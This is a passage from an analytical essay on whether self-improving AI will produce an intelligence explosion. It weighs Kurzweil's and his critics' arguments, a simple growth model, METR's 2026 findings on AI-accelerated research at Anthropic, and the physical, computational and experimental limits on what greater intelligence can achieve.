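Kurzweil clearly wants people to be part of the future he describes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in these technologies to the death of his father, whom he expects to bring back. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is a "mind file" and that "we have no backup". For someone who thinks this way, the merger matters because individuals would survive it.

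In Kurzweil's account, people who refuse the nanobots would also survive. They would see the machines as "transcendent servants" that met all their needs using a trivial fraction of machine capacity. This is close to Vinge's best case, in which people have the illusion of being masters. Kurzweil also writes in the 2001 essay that progress will "literally get out of our control", and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand "on the plug".

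In the 2024 book, Kurzweil is still optimistic but gives more weight to the possibility of failure. He writes that if people cannot meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, their survival is in question.

### Allen and the complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the Singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it somehow, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

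Allen's main reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted by the blog The Dish in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study reveals more variation. If so, better scanners could produce exponentially more data while understanding advanced only slowly. Allen and Greaves compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight, an example that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough without knowing how the parts work together.

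Kurzweil opens his rebuttal, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), by complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book. He had already given a more interesting answer in 2006, when he argued that the genome contains the design of the brain and compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. The design must therefore be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, which repeats the same patterns many times. He cites the work of the engineer Lloyd Watts, who modelled five parallel pathways of the human hearing system, as evidence that researchers can work out such patterns. Watts's software locates and identifies sounds in real time, using far less computation than the neurons it imitates.

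This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists must describe every neuron separately. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a grandmaster. The genome also leaves out everything a brain learns, and Kurzweil himself estimates that learning multiplies the brain's complexity more than ten million times.

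The complexity brake has held up poorly as an argument about AI. Developers took the last of Allen's three routes, using artificial neural networks to build very capable systems without first working out how the brain works, much as engineers built aeroplanes without simulating a bird. Kurzweil had said in 2006 that copying the brain was only one source of methods and served mainly to show that the software was achievable.

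Allen's complexity brake is a more serious problem for the merger. An engineer who wants to add simulated neurons to someone's neocortex needs to know what the existing neurons do and where a new connection would help. Success with language models doesn't directly supply this knowledge, although capable AI might speed up the neuroscience. So if Allen was right about the brain, the conversion of humans could fall far behind schedule while the machines that might replace us arrived on time.

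### Modis and the chosen milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is mostly lists of important events. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, for example, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line.

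The choice of events is a problem because recent ones seem more important to the people who make such lists. A scholar in 1500 would probably have named several turning points from the previous two centuries that nobody includes today. Kurzweil responds that he combined fifteen lists, from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped their events into 28 milestones, and the pattern remained. Combining lists reduces the effect of any one compiler's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same date.

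Kelly also pointed out that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's straight line to later dates, which made the Singularity seem permanently about to happen. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can project a line forward on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic and counts back from the present. He said the charts were meant to show only that acceleration had occurred. He is right about that, so the milestones don't support 2045 or any other date.

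Modis himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the milestones. He argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks almost exponential early on. The two curves differ by no more than about 10 per cent until a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, so they are hard to tell apart from early data. In 2002 Modis fitted both curves to his milestones, preferred the logistic one, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

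Kurzweil can answer that new technologies start new S-curves, and Modis that the whole chain may form one larger S-curve. Since Kurzweil accepts a physical limit, they disagree about how far away it is. I would not trust the milestones to settle that. Modis's fit also implied that we are about halfway through the lifetime of the universe, and I think that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 28 events chosen by people.

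### A trend or a law

Critics also object that the law of accelerating returns only describes what has happened so far. Unlike a law of physics, it doesn't specify what must happen under given conditions, so the price trends it describes can stop.

Kurzweil replies by comparing information technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he says, nobody can tell which company or project will succeed, but the overall progress of information technology is predictable.

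Averages can be steadier than the things that go into them. But physicists can repeat an experiment on a gas as often as they like, while there has been only one history of computing. Progress in computing also depends on funding, unlike the behaviour of a gas. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals, which suggests that it held partly because companies planned and paid for it. Kurzweil's law is more than a fitted trend, because he offers a cause, the feedback from better tools to better designs. Even so, it can last only as long as people keep finding improvements and paying for them.

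It also fits some technologies much better than others. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, posted on a discussion forum, raises the charge that he picks examples that suit him and leaves out technologies that broke the pattern. Passenger aircraft could be added as an example, since Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours in the 1970s and no airliner does so today.

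In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology. In 2024 he narrowed it to information technologies like computing, which he said get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. Aircraft are not a counterexample to this narrower claim. But to keep his large conclusions, he has to argue that almost everything of value will become an information technology, and he expects this because of nanotechnology. If a cheap desktop machine could assemble nearly any product from a design file, the cost of goods would fall with the cost of computing. Without such a machine, computers could keep getting cheaper while houses, copper mines and power stations improved at their usual pace.

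## Whether self-improving AI speeds up or slows down

In Kurzweil's model, computing power grows exponentially only because he assumes that doubling it doubles the rate at which knowledge grows. The intelligence explosion depends on a similar assumption about machines that improve themselves. I. J. Good thought that better designers would build still better designers. He may have been right, but if each improvement took longer to find than the last, the machines would keep improving without an explosion.

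### One equation

A simple equation covers the possibilities:

dI/dt = k I^m

I is the level of machine intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the pace at the start, and the exponent m measures how strongly the current level feeds back into further progress. The table shows how I changes if it starts at 1 and k is 1/18 per month.

| m | First doubling | Later doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
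|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 months | each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last | about 92 years |
| 1 | 12.5 months | all take the same time | 10.4 years |
| 2 | 9 months | each takes half as long as the last | just under 18 months |

With m = 2, the doublings take 9 months, 4½ months, 2¼ months and so on. As in Chalmers's example of ever-faster chip designers, the times add up to a finite total, here 18 months, at which point the formula goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

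Changing k affects only the timescale, so halving it would double every time in the table. Progress slows down if m is below 1, holds steady if m equals 1 and runs away if m is above 1. When m is close to 1, though, the difference takes years to show. A thousandfold gain takes about 15 years at m = 0.9 and about 7½ years at m = 1.1.

Progress in machine intelligence is hard to measure because nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to be exactly twice as intelligent as a person. Economists often measure algorithmic efficiency instead, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

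### Returns to research

m depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose that AIs do all the research on AI, and that AIs at twice the level do twice as much research in a month.

The loop accelerates if doubling research more than doubles the technology's level, which means r is greater than 1. If r is 1, each doubling of the level takes twice as much research as the last, but the researchers are also twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up. If r is ½, each doubling takes four times as much, so progress slows down.

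Under these assumptions, m = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives m = 1.5. For m to equal 2, r would have to be infinite, meaning that a team of fixed size could improve the technology by the same percentage every year forever. The loop can accelerate without this very strong assumption.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's 2010 argument has three steps. First, people will build AI of about human level. Second, that will lead to AI more intelligent than any human. Third, this will lead to AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The intelligence explosion happens in the third step, through Good's chain of machines that each design a better one.

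Such a chain could continue for ever and still produce only a limited total improvement. If the first redesign brought a 10 per cent improvement, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines would keep getting better but would never be more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

Chalmers rules this out with the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation could then improve on the last by 10 per cent, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would take 73 generations. If every generation took the same time, growth would be exponential, with m = 1. For m to exceed 1, the generations would have to get shorter or the improvements larger.

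Chalmers expects the improvements to get larger. He argues that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability, like that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example samples a single moment near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A curve that is steep at that point may flatten later. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis might still be true, but the Turing example gives little reason to believe it.

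### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively. One is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to Chalmers's mouse comparison, but it has less force against machine succession, which might need only a large population of machines about as capable as people.

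A more substantial reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Semiconductor companies kept up the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed about eighteen times as much research to do it.

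The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity rules out m = 2 in this case, but not an explosion. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r is about 5. If chips had done their own research, in proportion to their transistors, m would have been about 1.8 and progress would have accelerated sharply.

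Another of Thorstad's reasons is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chips did not do their own research, but even if they had, doubling their transistors would not have made them twice as good at it. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

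Some of that pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. When a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. It is unclear whether research ability behaves more like the rating or the odds, and m depends heavily on which.

Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. AI research has the same problem if people must still do some of the tasks, but there may be fewer of those tasks as AI improves. In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI both does more research per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. If that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the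 greatest possible speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred, so a bottleneck stops the explosion only if the share stops shrinking.

The remaining reason is physical. Energy, capital and the size of atoms all limit hardware, although those limits may lie far above human intelligence.

### The year the population became infinite

Thorstad also recalls a famous forecast of infinite growth. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

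N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. This is the growth equation again, with m very close to 2.

The formula was fairly accurate at first. It gives about 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The population was a little over 8 billion on the day the formula predicted it would become infinite.

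For most of history, more people produced more food and more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further. This feedback loop broke when families in richer countries began choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster could not have predicted when that would happen from two thousand years of data. However well a hyperbola fits past data, it is weak evidence about the future, because it must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, and its shape doesn't show when. It is more useful to ask whether the process that produced the curve will continue.

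### Growth despite diminishing returns

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that hyperbolic growth could happen even if ideas get much harder to find. Suppose machines can do every job, so that buying computers and robots adds workers. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If owners reinvest a fixed share s of output, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA.

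With A fixed, that is ordinary exponential growth. But as the machines multiply, they can also do more research, so A keeps rising even if r is well below 1, and every rise in A makes the machines multiply faster. Growth therefore accelerates even if no single technology has high returns to research. The link from greater wealth to more researchers, which broke for human populations, looks stronger here because richer companies generally do buy more computers.

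This reply shows that diminishing returns alone are not enough to determine whether growth will accelerate. It doesn't refute Thorstad, who is discussing machine intelligence and sets the economic claims aside, though he thinks they deserve serious consideration. The reply concerns the whole economy, including its factories, and a loop that has to build factories is slower than one that only rewrites software.

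Tom Davidson has studied the faster loop, in which AIs improve AI software while the supply of chips stays the same. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated that r for AI software is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. By the formula above, the median gives an m of about 1.2, the low end gives a negative m, and the high end gives about 1.7. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that automating the research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would produce more than ten.

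### What METR found at Anthropic

Better evidence appeared in November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

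METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

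METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. People still directed the work, mostly using AI as an assistant.

The figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

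Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement, especially about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

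If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speed-up in discovery requires the square of that speed-up in labour, or four to nine times.
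3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure needs to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which Anthropic staff using the best internal model similarly estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

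The third step in Cotra's arithmetic supports arguments both for and against an explosion. AI has to speed up researchers by more each year just to maintain the new pace. If its help stopped growing, progress would slow again.

### Algorithms, chips and experiments

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the recent growth in capabilities had come more from better algorithms than from more training compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer.

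Kaplan also compared the index with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. Most of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

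More chips require new factories and power stations, which take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips almost at once. If algorithms provide most of the gains, AI might improve itself a long way before it needs any new construction.

But researchers need chips to find the algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product. If AI made researchers a hundred times faster, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

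How serious this is depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important, and research labour rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. With σ = 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 1, as Cotra assumes, it rises tenfold. With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour would never take it past double.

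*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its main model, labour replaces computing power easily, so a software explosion could happen. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate falls to about zero, which means that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether important discoveries need full-sized experiments.

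METR's findings count somewhat against the severe version of the bottleneck, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. METR also saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data would stop further progress within twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the study. However, Anthropic's researchers were not limited to a fixed number of chips, as they would be in a pure software explosion.

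### From more code to more research

Faster coding doesn't speed up research to the same degree, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated the effect of eight times as much code on researchers who had previously spent half their time coding, assuming AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, it would multiply their total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

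That is far less than the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's calculation. AI may be helping a lot with the other half of the job, or labour may matter more than Cotra assumes. Something besides AI may also have contributed to the faster progress.

Controlled experiments should help, but they have become difficult to run. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR 2026). Among those who returned for a later study, AI cut the time by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the later study may have missed the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

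### What m looks like now

METR found that progress had accelerated, but m could still be below 1. The equation describes what happens when machines improve themselves with everything else held fixed, but AI companies have also been adding staff and chips rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. A company that suddenly acquires a large workforce of AI assistants will speed up for a while whatever the returns to research are, and may then slow down as it runs out of easy ideas.

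They therefore try to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They estimate that raising the Epoch index by one point requires algorithms to be about 15 per cent more efficient. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. With that value of r, the loop sustains itself if a model one point better makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. In the growth equation, this makes m about 0.6, assuming that extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

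The estimate is very sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs have still only tripled, r is about 2.1, a gain of 9 per cent is already enough, and m is about 1.1. With another estimate they cite, of 2.5-fold growth, m falls to about 0.4. So the best available numbers can't be used to tell whether m is above or below 1, although Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

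Even an m clearly above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Other improvements have low limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

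Reinforcement learning may have produced a spurt of this kind. *METR Time Horizons* discusses the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete. This length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The essay attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the total and can't keep growing so fast. METR's later finding at Anthropic is some evidence against a slowdown so far, but a year of data from one company can't rule one out.

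Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, since a period of rapid improvement doesn't show what comes next. Improvement could also pick up again after a plateau, because AI might learn to do the tasks that had been holding it back.

AI self-improvement could also accelerate without producing a successor to humanity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones are enough to speed up AI research. AI could become vastly better at designing AI while improving only slowly at tasks such as running a waterworks.

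## How far intelligence can rise and what it can achieve

Machines that improve themselves quickly might still reach a limit, or they might become much more intelligent but achieve little more as a result. The idea that intelligence scales without limit combines two claims, that machine intelligence can keep rising and that more intelligence keeps producing more results, such as better medicines or longer weather forecasts. The first claim is false if taken literally, but the physical limits are high enough to allow intelligence far above the human level. The second is true in some fields and badly wrong in others.

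### The physical ceilings

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat, in the random motion of molecules. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

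A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, given Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so a computer at Landauer's limit could do more than 10^19 such multiplications a second on a brain's power supply. That is over ten thousand times the 10^15 arithmetic operations a second that Carlsmith thinks would probably be enough to match what a brain does, given the right software.

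In 2020, chips used 100,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit they erased, and Carlsmith reports that engineers expected progress to level off while chips were still at least a thousand times above it. But machines can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million brains use. With that power, standard AI chips from 2020 could perform as many operations as about 330,000 brains, if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is right.

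Computers could also get below Landauer's limit by not erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to run the step backwards, so in principle it need not turn any energy into heat. In practice it would need extraordinarily precise hardware. It would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which produces heat.

Speed is also limited, even for reversible computers. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter if the system has more energy. The scientist Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined this limit with Einstein's E = mc² to get a maximum of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later version of the limit, in which an operation lasting a time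 t needs an energy of at least πħ/2t (ħ is Planck's reduced constant). A kilogram of matter could then perform up to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure.

To reach the limit, the computer would have to convert all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors alone could require shedding heat about as fast as the Sun does. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, is lower, at 10^40 operations per second. That is still 10^25 times Carlsmith's figure for a brain, which weighs a bit more than a kilogram. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach any of these limits, and getting close would probably take computers built at the scale of atoms.

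These figures refute "without limit", but they measure operations, and a machine could do a great many operations without thinking well. Kelly (2017), the writer who criticised Kurzweil's charts, asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be at our level or only slightly above it. He is right that the physics doesn't rule this out, but it would be quite a coincidence. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy people can get from food, and neither constraint has much to do with how well anything can think.

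### What a logarithm does to progress

Progress from today's machines towards the physical limits takes steadily more resources. On many tests, AI performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of points. The survey that Thorstad cites found this pattern in fields from chess to oil exploration. Kurzweil described a similar pattern when Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He replied that AI improves by levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly concluded that the effort was exploding while the output rose one level at a time.

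Steady progress therefore depends on inputs that keep multiplying. Suppose chips and algorithms together give developers ten times as much effective computing each year, and this adds ten points a year to some score. If the growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the next ten points would take between six and seven years. The logarithmic scale also reduces how much improvement is possible within physical limits. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 10^25 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, which is only 25 equal steps on this scale, each a tenfold increase in computing.

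A steady rise in test scores can produce sudden changes in which jobs machines can do. For a given kind of task, the success rate usually follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the computing used. If a tenfold increase in computing takes a machine from 10 to 90 per cent on one kind of task, the same increase takes it from 1 to 45 per cent on a harder kind whose curve has the same shape. A company would probably not use a machine that succeeded once in a hundred attempts, but it might reorganise a department around one that succeeded nearly half the time.

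A logarithmic curve keeps rising as long as its input keeps multiplying, so it does not imply a ceiling. Whether the inputs will keep multiplying depends on money, electricity and the speed of AI research.

### Hard problems

More intelligence can also fail to produce results because the problem itself is too hard. Suppose a planner wants to choose the best combination of sites for power stations from a list. Each site is a yes-or-no choice, so n sites give 2^n combinations. Every additional site doubles the work of checking them all, and a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more sites in the same time. Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, running for a year, could check every combination for about 193 sites, so a planner with 300 would need another method.

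Intelligent planners look for shortcuts, but most experts believe that for a large family of problems, called NP-hard, no shortcut is fast in every case. Settling for a nearly perfect answer doesn't always help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which limits what AIs can do.

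This limit concerns the worst cases, which most work doesn't consist of. Delivery companies plan tolerable routes every morning, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard. A machine could replace a human planner by being slightly better or much cheaper, without finding the shortest route.

### Chaos

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict certain systems, because small errors in the starting measurements keep multiplying. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a mathematical study of AI weather models, gives a doubling time of 1.5 to 2.3 days for errors in weather forecasts.

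Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles exactly every two days, and meteorologists learn to measure the state of the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after about twenty days the error would be as large as it used to be at the start. The better measurements would therefore extend the forecast by about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement, making a million in all, would add another twenty.

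The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what meteorologists call the real butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster. Small errors affect small, quick movements of air first and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and forecasts have a finite limit however accurate the instruments become. Meteorologists have traditionally put that limit at about two weeks.

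That number is now in some doubt. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) describes a search for starting conditions from which GraphCast, an AI weather model, would have predicted the weather of 2020. Small adjustments to the recorded conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. But the researchers found the adjustments by working backwards from the weather that followed, which a forecaster cannot do. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by only 21 per cent at best, so the adjustments were probably in large part compensating for GraphCast's faults.

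Forecasters have also been wrong about what such limits imply. According to one older estimate, predicting the weather purely from past records would require about 10^30 years of them, but AI models do it well with about forty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this works partly because the training data leave out the small, fast movements through which errors spread. The models learn the average effect of those movements on the larger weather without tracking them. In tests of one such model, Pangu-Weather, a version that used one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version that used one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days.

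A good enough method can therefore get much more out of the same measurements, especially if it leaves out details that nobody needs, but it still can't predict which street will flood three weeks from now.

### Experiments that take their own time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no machine could work out how the human body ages just by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and greater intelligence wouldn't make cells grow faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would also still need a particle collider.

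Kelly argues that simulation does not remove the need for real-world tests, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check against reality whether the omission mattered. For example, a direct trial of a drug that people take at forty to prevent dementia at seventy would last thirty years, whoever designed it. Researchers could save most of that time by finding a chemical in the blood that gives early warning of dementia, but they would first need good evidence that it does.

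Kelly's argument is very strong against the idea of a machine that cures ageing in an afternoon, but weaker against one that does in fifteen years what would have taken people sixty. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, run more of them in parallel and notice more in each result. They may also find that someone has already collected the data for another purpose.

### Proofs and hurricanes

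The results of 2026 differ between fields roughly as these obstacles would suggest. In mathematics, AI settled questions that people had failed to answer for generations. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In September, according to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent.

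Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check each attempt. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts, and the checker can identify any that succeed. Computational hardness still applies, so some theorems may have no proof that any machine could find.

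Hurricane forecasting also improved in 2026, but only by about one day of warning. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and said that this was worth about a decade of progress in meteorology. The extra day matters a great deal to a town that has to evacuate. Human specialists still choose between forecasts and blend them, because individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to a US National Hurricane Center official quoted in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

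The comparison is a little unfair, since DeepMind's forecaster is a specialised weather model and Claude is a general one. It would be fairer to have thousands of general-purpose agents work on hurricane forecasting. They might well find a better method, but they would still have to start from imperfect measurements of a chaotic atmosphere.

Most of the work that keeps a civilisation going lies between these cases, and people can often avoid the hard part. The managers of a waterworks can't predict next month's rain, so they build a reservoir. Machines could do the same. Hard problems, chaos and slow experiments also limit people at least as much as they limit machines, so they do little to prevent machines from outperforming people.

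### Whether intelligence is one quantity

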